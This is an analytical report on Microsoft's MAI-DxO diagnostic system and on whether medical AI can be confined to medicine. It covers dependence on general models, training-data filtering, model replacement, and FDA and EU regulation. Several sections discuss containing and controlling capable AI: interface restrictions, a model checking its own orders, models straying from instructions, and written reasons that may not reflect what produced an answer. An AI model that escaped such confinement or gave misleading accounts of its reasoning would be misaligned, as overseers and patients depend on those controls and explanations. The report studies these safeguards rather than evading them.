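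DxDirector, a model with seven billion weights, beat o1-preview at step-by-step diagnosis, which is strong evidence that such diagnosis does not need a giant general model each time it runs. But the result may not carry over to SDBench. DxDirector was trained for the exact format of the test, while the general models had only a prompt describing it. GPT-4o wrote the steps in the training examples and also played the physician who supplied findings in the test, so DxDirector may have learned to ask for things in a way that suited GPT-4o. Most of the test cases came from case reports in PubMed Central, and the first stage of training used PubMed papers, so any overlap would inflate DxDirector's score. The comparison also left out o3 and GPT-5, the models behind Microsoft's headline results.

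DxDirector also needed general models at every stage of its development. It got its language ability from Llama-2-7B and its examples of reasoning from two OpenAI models. All its tests were medical, so the tests don't show how much of Llama's general ability it kept. Llama-2-7B was weak by 2026 standards, so DxDirector is probably weak outside medicine, but confirming this would require testing.

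### Microsoft's own general model

Microsoft could stop depending on other companies without giving up general-purpose models. In June 2026 it announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that activates 35 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each fragment of text. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) says the company trained it without distillation from other developers' models, on the grounds that a model trained to imitate another remains tied to that model's design choices. Customers have been able to try it in a public preview since August.

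The model's training data is general, as are its uses. The Stack quotes its model card, which describes 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from the web, public code, books, academic papers, news and "domain-specific materials". The quoted passage does not give the share that was medical. Microsoft's announcement focuses on mathematics, science, coding and users' preferences. It reports 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and a coding score level with Claude Opus 4.6. These scores are little evidence of how well the model would simulate a panel of doctors.

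Сизов does not list Microsoft among the companies for the Science study, so there is no sign that the researchers ran MAI-DxO on MAI-Thinking-1. Such a test would show whether Microsoft could supply the whole system, but the system would still depend just as much on a general-purpose model.

Microsoft tends to build specialized models from models it already has. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how engineers used reinforcement learning to train MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model, further on spreadsheet tasks. In user feedback, the resulting Excel model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at a lower cost. Microsoft presents this as a test of whether coding abilities would transfer to office work, and plans to use the same approach for Outlook, PowerPoint and other products. According to The Stack, Microsoft also offers to tune its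 models for outside customers and has done so for the consultancy McKinsey and the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes.

The Excel model became a specialist in its last stage of training. It started with the weights of a coding model, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that anyone tried to remove its ability to program.

### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft's most direct move towards a medical model is a joint project with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, which announced it in June 2026 as "a frontier AI model designed specifically for healthcare". Сизов reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch the release is planned for 2027. In late October 2026, the latest models on Microsoft AI's website covered code, speech, transcription, reasoning and images, but not medicine.

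Mayo will contribute de-identified clinical records, including longitudinal ones, which follow the same patients over time. Particle News' *mayo clinic and microsoft announce joint frontier ai model for healthcare* describes these records as the primary foundation for training and adds that Mayo will own the model. Particle News is an aggregator, so both details need confirmation from Mayo and Microsoft. The announcements do not give the number of records, the mix of notes, scans and test results, or the share of non-medical text in the training data.

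They also leave out the model's starting point. Microsoft could train the model from scratch on mostly medical data, or it could further train MAI-Thinking-1 or another of its general models. Mayo Clinic calls the model "purpose-built for healthcare" and contrasts it with general-purpose AI, but either method would fit that description. Training from scratch is possible, since Microsoft and Mayo have worked on narrower medical AI before, including a model for radiology images.

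Microsoft seems more likely to start from a general-purpose model. Rogerson (2026) reports in *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop AI healthcare model* that the model should support "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning", and Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company expects it to improve Copilot Health. A product that talks to patients needs ordinary language and everyday knowledge, and hospital records would be a poor source of both. Microsoft already has models with both, and the Excel project also started from a general model.

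A narrower model would suit one of Suleyman's aims, predicting how a patient's medical record will develop, where he expects a breakthrough in 2027. Such a model could learn to predict the next diagnosis or test result from millions of past records without learning to write software. But choosing questions on SDBench is a different skill, and one model may not be the best way to do both.

### What a medical-only model would have to show

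To show that a medical-only model could replace a general one, it would need to match the general model on SDBench while doing much worse outside medicine. High diagnostic accuracy alone would not show this, because a medical version of GPT-5 could be highly accurate and still write software as well as the original.

For the first half of the test, researchers would run both models inside the same MAI-DxO panel, with the same Gatekeeper and Judge. GPT-5's 83.2% on the CPC cases is a natural target. With 304 cases, the difference between two scores near 83% has a margin of error of about six points if the samples are independent. A medical model that scored 80% could therefore be equal to GPT-5 or clearly worse. Comparing the models' results case by case would usually narrow the margin, and adding the 325 emergency cases would also help.

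For the second half, the researchers would give both models tasks in fields far from medicine, such as programming, law and engineering. Chemistry and biology would be poor choices because a good diagnostician needs some of both, as in the hand-sanitizer case. The researchers would also need to prompt the medical model carefully, since a short prompt can understate a model's ability, as it did with GPT-5.5.

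If a medical model solved 82% of the CPC cases but almost none of the programming tasks that GPT-5 could do, that would be strong evidence that this kind of diagnosis does not require broad ability. If it also solved most of the programming tasks, the result would show only that Microsoft had another capable model to choose from.

A medical model's failure on SDBench would be harder to interpret. The model might lack something that general training provides, or it might be smaller or have had less training. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on medical text alone and the other on a mixture of medical and general text. Comparing Gemma with MedGemma wouldn't separate them, because MedGemma had Gemma's general training first.

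Researchers could still learn from a cheaper experiment that runs Baichuan-M3 and Qwen3 on SDBench, each with the baseline prompt and inside a rebuilt MAI-DxO panel. The difference between the two models' scores would show what medical training adds to sequential diagnosis. If that difference were smaller inside the panel, Microsoft's prompts and the medical training would be providing some of the same skill.

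## Can a medical system be confined to medicine when its model is general?

Nobody has shown that a medical-only model could replace the general-purpose model underlying MAI-DxO. Yet Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman has used MAI-DxO as his main example of a safer kind of superintelligence, one that stays within a single field. Whether the example fits depends on what has to stay within medicine: the model's abilities, the actions the product can take, or the purposes people may use it for.

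### What Microsoft has claimed

Suleyman (2025) set out the idea in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November, when he announced a new research team under his leadership. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He fears that such a system would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep containing it (securing and controlling it) and aligning it (making it care enough about humans not to harm them) forever. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to this problem.

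His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that work on particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". He also wants limits on how much these systems do on their own. His leading example is medicine, where he cites MAI-DxO's 85% score as progress. He writes that the approach "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because it involves a series of specialised systems.

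Some of this wording is cautious. "Tend towards" stops short of a promise, and near the end Suleyman says only that he hopes domain limits and restricted autonomy can avoid some of the risks. Elsewhere he is bolder, describing AI that always serves people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Suleyman (2025) wrote in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate, that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

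However, Microsoft's programme was never limited to specialised systems. The first application in Suleyman's essay is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported. A companion that can teach any student any subject has to be about as general as ChatGPT.

Press coverage of the launch also described a general effort. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Suleyman planned to build "frontier models", usually meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race for artificial general intelligence. Suleyman rejects the idea of such a race in his essay. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, linked the new team to the loosening of limits that came with Microsoft's OpenAI deal. Albergotti (2025), in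 *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, emphasized the safety pledge more and reported that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep humans in control.

By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the team. He told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, about a plan to build Microsoft's own frontier models and tune them for specific industries, with self-sufficiency as the long-term aim. Under that plan, a specialised system would start as a general model.

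According to Сизов, the definition of medical superintelligence in Microsoft's October 2026 statement covers all stages of care. Meeting it would be much harder than diagnosing diseases better than a family doctor. The stages of care run from a first phone call to years of follow-up, and coordinating them involves planning, scheduling, persuading people and spending money. The definition sets a minimum for what the system can do but no maximum, so a model that outperformed every hospital and could also break into computer networks would meet it.

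### Three levels of confinement

A developer can try to keep an AI system within medicine at three levels.

| Level | What confinement means there | MAI-DxO's position |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model can do little outside medicine, whoever runs it | Not confined |
| The surrounding system | Software asks the model only for medical work and carries out only medical actions | Narrowly confined |
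| Use | Contracts, laws and hospital rules forbid other purposes | Confined to research for now |

MAI-DxO prompts its underlying model only for diagnosis and does not change the model's weights. GPT-5 can therefore still write software or draft a lease when MAI-DxO uses it to diagnose a patient.

The system around the model is much more restricted than the model itself. The panel can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and SDBench gives it no way to send an email or run a program. Microsoft's pricing software already matches nearly all test orders to billing codes, so a hospital could reject any order that didn't match. Questions are harder to control because the model writes them in free text. On the benchmark they go to the Gatekeeper, but in a clinic they would go to patients, whom they could frighten or mislead.

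How well a limit holds also depends on what enforces it. Dr. Checklist checks that the panel's test names are valid, but the same model that chose the tests also plays Dr. Checklist. In *LLMs Alone Won’t Bring Us Medical Superintelligence*, Mullie (2026) argues that today's language models cannot consistently follow exact instructions and may fail at a problem almost identical to one they have just solved. Mullie is chief AI researcher at Doximity, which has its own products to sell, but the point is hard to dispute.

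Suppose a hospital group runs 5,000 consultations a day, each lasting ten turns, and the model ignores an instruction to stick to medicine once in 10,000 turns. It would stray five times a day. The instruction would have already failed in those cases, but ordinary software that accepts only three kinds of action would make most of the lapses harmless.

King and Nori described MAI-DxO in 2025 as a research demonstration that was not approved for clinical care. In the planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess, human doctors will still decide whether patients can safely go home, according to Сизов.

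The limits on the surrounding system and on use apply to MAI-DxO but not to its underlying model. OpenAI's other customers can use GPT-5 without MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors. Some of the models Microsoft tested, such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, have weights that anyone can download. A hospital that ran MAI-DxO on one of them would have the whole general model on its own computers, and staff could run it without Microsoft's software.

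### The argument from dependence

The case against Microsoft's claim can be set out in five steps:

1. MAI-DxO's diagnostic skill comes mainly from its underlying model.
2. That model is general-purpose.
3. Anyone who builds medical superintelligence this way must therefore build or buy a very capable general system first.
4. A very capable general system brings the alignment and containment problems that a domain-specific one was meant to reduce.
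5. So building medical superintelligence this way does not avoid those problems.

People disagree about how much the underlying models matter relative to the orchestration. Yesil, a physician and clinical biochemist, writes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) that the gains come largely from the models. Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has stressed the orchestration. He told Wired that agents debating in a chain are "what's going to drive us closer to medical superintelligence", a remark that appears in Heise's *On the way to medical superintelligence*. He also told Kantrowitz, in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2025), that as models become commodities, the value will lie in the final layer of orchestration.

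GPT-5's results support Yesil's view more than those of weaker models do, since it did almost as well on the CPC cases without the panel as with it. But Microsoft would still need the model even if orchestration supplied half the skill. Suleyman's remark about commodities is a claim about where the profit will be, and Microsoft can depend on a commodity model just as a hospital depends on electricity.

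It is harder to say how capable the general model has to be. Orchestration can reduce the general ability needed for a given medical result. Inside MAI-DxO, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model from 2025, scored nearly twice as high as physicians with reference material, and it is presumably not the kind of system that Suleyman wants to contain. If Microsoft could reduce the ability needed much further, the third step would still be true but would matter less, because a modest general system would be enough.

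So far, Flash with the panel has scored below GPT-5 without it. Microsoft also wants to outperform the best health systems, which is a higher target than outperforming the physicians in its study. A model as weak as Flash probably could not do that with better prompts alone.

The second step holds for every underlying model whose results Microsoft has reported. The third holds for MAI-DxO's method but not for every possible method, and the planned Mayo Clinic model could be an exception.

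The fourth step is weaker than it looks. The system Suleyman fears improves itself and acts with great autonomy. GPT-5 does neither when it plays the roles of five doctors for a few turns and then stops. A general model can have broad knowledge without being hard to control. The step is convincing only if medical superintelligence requires a general model much stronger than today's. That seems likely given Microsoft's high standard for medical superintelligence, but the SDBench results cannot establish it.

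Microsoft could also reply that OpenAI would have built GPT-5 anyway, and that MAI-DxO brings OpenAI some revenue but adds no new general system. This is a fair defence of the product but a poor one of the larger claim. Suleyman presented MAI-DxO as an example of a different path, and this reply makes it a by-product of the race to build general systems that he says he rejects. Whether MAI-DxO behaves well also depends partly on how well OpenAI aligned GPT-5, so it cannot be safe "regardless of the status" of alignment research.

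### A narrow interface

The best defence of Microsoft's position is that a product can be safe even if its model is general. The harm a model can do depends on the actions available to it, and a model that can hack can't use that skill if its software only lets it order blood tests. A hospital can log every action, require a doctor's signature on each order and keep the system off the internet. It doesn't need to know everything the model can do, because the software blocks any action that isn't explicitly permitted. King and Nori make the related argument that orchestration can improve safety and transparency and makes a system easier to audit.

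This defence largely works for a diagnostic adviser. MAI-DxO in its present form is unlikely to cause trouble outside medicine, and its remaining risks are mostly medical, such as a tired doctor accepting a wrong diagnosis.

The defence weakens as the system takes on more of what Microsoft now includes in medical superintelligence. If a woman's scan showed a possible lung tumour, a system that coordinated her care would book the biopsy, ask her insurer to approve it and tell her when to stop taking her blood thinner. If the biopsy machine broke down, the system would find her another hospital and send her records there. These tasks all have a medical purpose, but they involve sending messages to outsiders, committing money, changing a treatment and moving private data, which are also ways an AI agent in any office could do damage.

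Designers could still limit these actions with spending caps, fixed message templates and human approval, but each limit would reduce the speed and flexibility that were supposed to help the system outperform the best hospitals. A person who had to approve every message would soon become the slowest part of the process, and approving messages without reading them would provide no protection. Microsoft will therefore find it difficult to combine a narrow interface with very broad coordination.

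Suleyman writes that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments will have to coordinate to overcome this problem. Until they do, a hospital may well prefer a rival product with fewer restrictions.

### Separating out a medical model later

Microsoft could instead distil a smaller medical model from the general one and give hospitals only the smaller model. DxDirector-7B, whose training examples came from OpenAI models, shows that this is realistic.

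This would improve safety. Thousands of hospitals would run a model with strong medical skills but weak general abilities, and the powerful teacher model would stay in a few well-guarded data centres. A thief who stole the hospital model, or an employee who misused it, could do less damage than with the teacher model.

But somebody would still have to build the teacher model first. Separation helps with dangers that arise when many people use a model, but not with those that arise while its developer is training and testing it. Suleyman's essay is largely about the second kind, since he worries about systems that constantly evolve and improve.

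The medical model may also never fully separate from general models. Сизов reports that Suleyman expects a "flywheel" in medicine, in which a company deploys a model, finds its weaknesses and corrects them, as already happened with chat and coding. The medical model would remain dependent on a stronger general model if each round of corrections needed fresh examples from it, but could gradually become independent if the corrections came from doctors and patient outcomes instead. Which happens will depend on whether a model can learn to reason as well from hospital data as from a strong general model, and nobody has published a test of that at the level of GPT-5.

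### Filtering the training data

A developer could also control what the model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by trying to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of language models.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier reviewed them. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

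This is the best evidence that a model can be confined through its weights. A user can get around a refusal with a clever prompt, but would find it much harder to extract knowledge the model never acquired.

However, O'Brien and colleagues removed only one small topic, whereas a developer building a medical-only model would have to remove almost all text that isn't medical. Models also learn language and everyday facts from that general text, and nobody knows how much of it a model can do without and still diagnose well.

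This kind of filter is also hard to apply to medicine, because a system that diagnoses infections and poisonings has to know how germs spread and what toxins do to the body, and some of that knowledge is close to what the filter is meant to remove. A model confined to medicine would therefore keep more dangerous knowledge of biology than a general model with a good filter. A hospital worried about catastrophic misuse might be safer with the filtered general model.

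O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or a search tool retrieved.

### What SDBench cannot tell either side

One could object that this debate reads too much into one benchmark. Yesil points out that diagnostic accuracy is not the same as a good outcome for the patient. The benchmark's cases are also simulations, although Yesil's description of them as static is not quite right, since the examinee has to ask for every finding. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, most studies in which AI matches or beats doctors use simulated or neatly structured cases, and their results do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

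This weakens Microsoft's case. Suleyman calls the 2025 results a sign of progress towards medical superintelligence, but he overstates them. He writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but that was their average. He adds that doctors order many more expensive tests, although the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85% accuracy had higher testing costs than the doctors did.

If a high score on SDBench is not medical superintelligence, the argument from dependence is also weaker, because the finding that GPT-5 accounts for most of the performance on SDBench does not prove that medical superintelligence will need a general model. Treatment, long-term prediction and coordination may require different skills, and a narrower model might be enough for some of them.

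Suleyman offered MAI-DxO as an example of what a "narrower form" of superintelligence can achieve, but its result came from o3, a general model. The result shows what a general model can do when software restricts it to medical tasks. It cannot show that narrow systems are capable enough, because no system with narrow abilities took the test.

### Does hard diagnosis need general reasoning?

Confining a model to medicine in its weights would be much less attractive if difficult diagnosis depended on general intelligence. Nori and colleagues come close to suggesting that it does when they explain why MAI-DxO beat the doctors. They write that doctors have to choose between breadth and depth, but that frontier language models "combine the generalist's range with specialists' depth" and can reason across specialties.

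The breadth they describe is within medicine. To beat a family doctor on the journal's cases, a model has to know about kidneys, skin and rare cancers, but not about contract law. Taken literally, their explanation supports a model trained on all of medicine, which would be very broad but still confined to one domain.

Diagnosis also draws on knowledge that medical textbooks may not state. The hand-sanitizer case depended on what a person in alcohol withdrawal might find to drink on a ward, and the scurvy case depended partly on diet. Travel, work, pets and hobbies can matter too. This is a good reason to train a medical model on more than medical text, but a developer could add a lot of everyday knowledge without teaching the model to program.

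Reasoning is harder to confine to medicine than knowledge is. A good diagnostician notices a finding that doesn't fit, keeps a rival explanation in mind and works out which question would decide between the explanations. A programmer looking for a bug does much the same. The medical exam results of OpenAI's o1-preview suggest that this skill carries over from general training to medicine. It is less clear whether a model that had learned to reason only on medical cases could apply the skill to other fields.

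Confining a system to medicine could become even harder if developers remove the limits that Mullie sees in today's models. One of these limits is that language models do not reliably learn from experience. Hospitals would welcome a system that could learn from its own mistakes, but Suleyman describes an open-ended ability of "learning to learn" as the mark of the superintelligence that worries him. A medical system with that ability might not stay medical for long unless its designers restricted what it could learn from.

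A medical model that reasoned well would be confined mainly by its ignorance of other subjects. A clever doctor who has never written a program can still follow a programming manual, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts they had never learned when those facts were supplied. So the better the model reasoned, the less protection its ignorance would provide. A hospital would have to control what the model could read as well as what it could do.

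## Who answers for the system when its model can be replaced?

Language models change every few months, much faster than hospitals replace equipment. Nori and colleagues say MAI-DxO's model-agnostic design addresses this because hospitals don't need to "version chase" each new release.

As a claim about engineering, this is mostly right. A hospital could skip a release without falling far behind, since the o3 panel of 2025 and the GPT-5 panel of 2026 scored within two points of each other. But replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 lowered accuracy on the CPC cases under the baseline prompt and raised it inside MAI-DxO, so the model's own score was a poor predictor of the system's. Someone has to test each new combination of model and system before patients depend on it, and it is not obvious who that should be.

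### What needs testing again

The obvious way to test a replacement model is to measure the panel's overall accuracy with the same Gatekeeper and Judge as before, but two models with the same average can misdiagnose different patients. A new model might catch more rare cancers and miss more heart infections, and a hospital would want to know that before switching.

The threshold for stopping also needs checking, because the underlying model estimates the certainty. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the old model is right 80% of the time when its estimated certainty is 80%. If the new model is right only 65% of the time at the same estimated certainty, the panel will stop too early, even though Microsoft's rule has not changed. Test costs, the validity of test names and the wording of questions to patients could also change with the model.

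A hospital can't do all this by replaying old conversations, because a new model will ask different questions and the record contains answers only to the old ones. The tester needs either new patients or a simulated one, such as SDBench's Gatekeeper.

The test also needs many cases. If both models solve the same number of cases out of *n*, and *d* is the share of cases that only one of them solves, the tester can rule out with 95% confidence a loss larger than about 1.645 × √(d/n). With *d* at 20%, a tie on all 304 CPC cases would rule out a loss of more than about four percentage points, while a tie on the 56 most recent cases would rule out only a loss of more than about ten. Ruling out a loss of more than two points would take roughly 1,350 cases, and they should be recent enough that the new model has not trained on them.

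박 reports that Microsoft has released SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator, which helps with part of this. Without MAI-DxO's prompts, an outside group can easily test a new model alone but has to rebuild the panel to test the system. The GPT-5.5 results show why testing the model alone is a poor substitute for testing the system.

### An update under American law

No commercial version of MAI-DxO exists yet, but if Microsoft sold one to a hospital, it could later replace GPT-5 in it with GPT-5.5. Microsoft knew in 2025 that it would need a legal way to sell such a product, and Medical Economics listed "establishing regulatory pathways" among the next steps after that year's announcement.

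Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has any say depends first on whether the product is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that category, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, sets out how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
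2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reproduces this wording.

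A version of MAI-DxO that reads typed findings and gives a doctor a ranked list of diseases with reasons might well fall outside the FDA's device rules. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that offers clinicians a list of possible diagnoses can fall outside them, unlike software that establishes the diagnosis itself. MAI-DxO ends each case with a single answer, which used to be a bigger problem. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now uses "enforcement discretion," meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and that meets the other criteria.

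The fourth criterion is harder for a language model to meet. A doctor can check whether a biopsy supports the disease the panel named, but can't easily check why the panel left another disease off its list. The reasons a model writes down may not be what led it to its answer.

The FDA's guidance also no longer counts the software's level of automation or the urgency of the decision against it under the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. An emergency version of MAI-DxO could still fail the fourth criterion, because a doctor with three minutes to act may be unable to review the panel's reasoning.

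A version that questions patients directly is much more likely to count as a medical device, because the exemption covers recommendations to professionals. The classification also depends heavily on what the maker says the product is for. Microsoft already sells patients a health product, Copilot Health, which it says is not intended to deliver clinical diagnoses, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*.

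If the Boston product is exempt, Microsoft can make its Monday switch from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without telling the FDA, which would have reviewed neither model in the product. If the product is a device, Microsoft has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that does all the medical reasoning surely could, so Microsoft would normally have to make a new submission to the FDA.

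In December 2022, Congress created a way for manufacturers to avoid repeated submissions. A manufacturer can attach a predetermined change control plan to its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

These plans suit a company that retrains its own model on more of the same kind of data. They fit MAI-DxO less well, because in 2026 Microsoft cannot describe a model that OpenAI will train in 2027. Microsoft could instead describe the test a new model must pass. The plan might allow any underlying model that, when used in the panel, scores no more than two points below the old one on 1,350 new cases and misses no more heart attacks or serious infections. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended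 plan. Microsoft could much more easily defend a switch between two named versions, with results for both.

The FDA knows its rules predate this kind of product. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework ranks a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A system that advises a specialist would rank well below one that sorts patients in a waiting room, even if both ran on GPT-5.

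PYMNTS reports in *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency is also considering whether some of these devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. SDBench is close to such an exam. The comparison with a doctor's licence fails after the exam, however, because the system's model can be replaced. A pass would therefore have to apply only to a particular combination of model and orchestration, and lapse when either changed. Reuter (2026) writes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, and the agency's paper is not binding for now.

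### The same update in Europe

A hospital in Munich that bought the same product would face different rules, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnosing individual patients is generally a device and belongs at least to class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool for emergency departments could easily fall into class III.

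In all three classes, the product has to be certified by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to assess devices. Microsoft would be the manufacturer and would need the notified body's approval before any change of model that could affect safety or performance. Making such a change without approval would be unlawful in Germany, though the same change might need no permission in the United States.

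The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for suppliers of the general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to document them and inform companies that build on them about their capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons and loss of human control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

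OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the August 2025 deadline, so the duties applied to it immediately. A hospital that switched MAI-DxO from o3 to GPT-5 would therefore gain better legal protection, and the system's score would change slightly.

These duties stay with OpenAI when Microsoft uses GPT-5 in MAI-DxO. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification is very large. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orchestration does not change the model's weights. If Microsoft used its own MAI-Thinking-1, it would have both sets of duties.

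The AI Act also has rules for AI inside medical devices, including a requirement for human oversight by the hospital that uses the device. The rules would let a manufacturer specify some changes in advance, much like an American change control plan. They are not yet in force. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by a year.

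### Who has to do what

The table follows the Monday switch for a product that counts as a device in both places.

| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, which makes the product | Tests the change, then files a new submission or follows its authorised plan; reports deaths and serious injuries | Tests the change and gets the notified body's approval; reports serious incidents |
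| OpenAI, which develops the model | Has no device duties merely for supplying a general-purpose model | Documents the model, informs Microsoft of its limits and manages systemic risks |
| The hospital | Reports deaths and serious injuries linked to the device; answers for its care under malpractice law | Follows the manufacturer's instructions; gains further oversight duties when the AI Act's device rules apply |

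The AI Act requires documentation of a model, but none of these duties obliges OpenAI to keep GPT-5 on sale for as long as a hospital product needs it. Neither the European nor the American rules require anyone to test the new combination on the Munich or Boston hospital's own patients before the switch, although those patients may be older, speak other languages or have different diseases from the ones in Microsoft's tests. When the American product is exempt from the device rules, most of the middle column no longer applies, so the hospital has to rely on its contract and the doctor has to answer in court.

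Liability law fills part of the gap after someone has been harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving negligence, even if a manufacturer's update introduced the defect. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable. But a patient would still have to show that the system was defective, and a wrong answer in a hard case is not always a defect, since good doctors also give wrong answers.

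A hospital could use its contract with Microsoft to require a dated version of the model, several months' notice before a change, and a period when both versions are available for comparison. The software should also record which version gave each piece of advice. Without that record, someone investigating a missed stroke six months later might test the wrong model.

### When a supplier or a government withdraws the model

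Microsoft and OpenAI have recently become less dependent on each other. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the two companies amended their partnership in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to serve its products through any cloud company. The article also notes that Microsoft's earlier models often drew on those of its rivals: the Phi family learned from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and MAI-DS-R1 was an adapted DeepSeek-R1.

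The April change lets a hospital that falls out with Microsoft look for the same OpenAI model from another cloud company, but it also gives Microsoft more reason to put its own models into its products. On 7 July Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was replacing some OpenAI and Anthropic models in Excel and Outlook with its own to save money, according to 新智元's *全球办公AI王座易主！GPT-5.6接管微软全家桶，数亿打工人集体换脑* (2026). Days later GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Switching models this often does little harm in a spreadsheet, where the user can usually see a bad result, but it would be reckless in a diagnostic product without the tests described above.

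Governments can also remove a model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models came back on 1 July. Later that month, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public after a preview limited to about 20 government-approved partners, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-5.6开放，跑分之外的隐忧* (2026).

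A hospital whose diagnostic system ran on one of the two Anthropic models would have lost the system for 19 days. MAI-DxO's design would have let the hospital move the panel to another company's model without new software. But 19 days is too short to collect and grade 1,350 cases to test that model. The hospital would have been protected only if it had tested the replacement beforehand and repeated the test whenever either model changed.

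The spare model also has to be good enough. Judging by the CPC results, a hospital that fell back from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash would misdiagnose about 14 more of every 100 hard cases. The hospital might do better to suspend the system and rely on its doctors, especially if they had kept in practice. A spare from a second American company also wouldn't help if the government restricted several companies at once, or if both models ran in the same data centre and it failed.

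Models with downloadable weights protect better against withdrawal. A hospital that keeps a copy of Llama 4 Maverick or DeepSeek-R1 can run it for years, and nobody can alter it without the hospital's knowledge. But the hospital has to secure and maintain the model itself, and the version it tested slowly falls behind newer models.

The planned Mayo Clinic model would shift the dependence without removing it. Mayo Clinic says it will first use the model in its own clinical environment and continuously refine it through real-world use. Mayo would have far more control over the model than an ordinary customer, but the model would need continual retesting because it would keep changing.

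### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft's next test of MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their ordinary care, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Сизов reports that Dominic King expects the study to be the largest of its kind and that it will cover both urgent-care sites and emergency departments. Reuters reports that the researchers will also test how well the system sorts patients in waiting rooms by urgency.

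This is a sensible first step, because a wrong recommendation need not affect anyone's treatment. For the same reason, the study can show how often MAI-DxO agrees with doctors but not whether patients fare better with its advice. Google had already gone further in one respect, by having its conversational system AMIE take part in real patient visits, also with Beth Israel, while doctors supervised live. The results appeared in The Lancet in October 2026.

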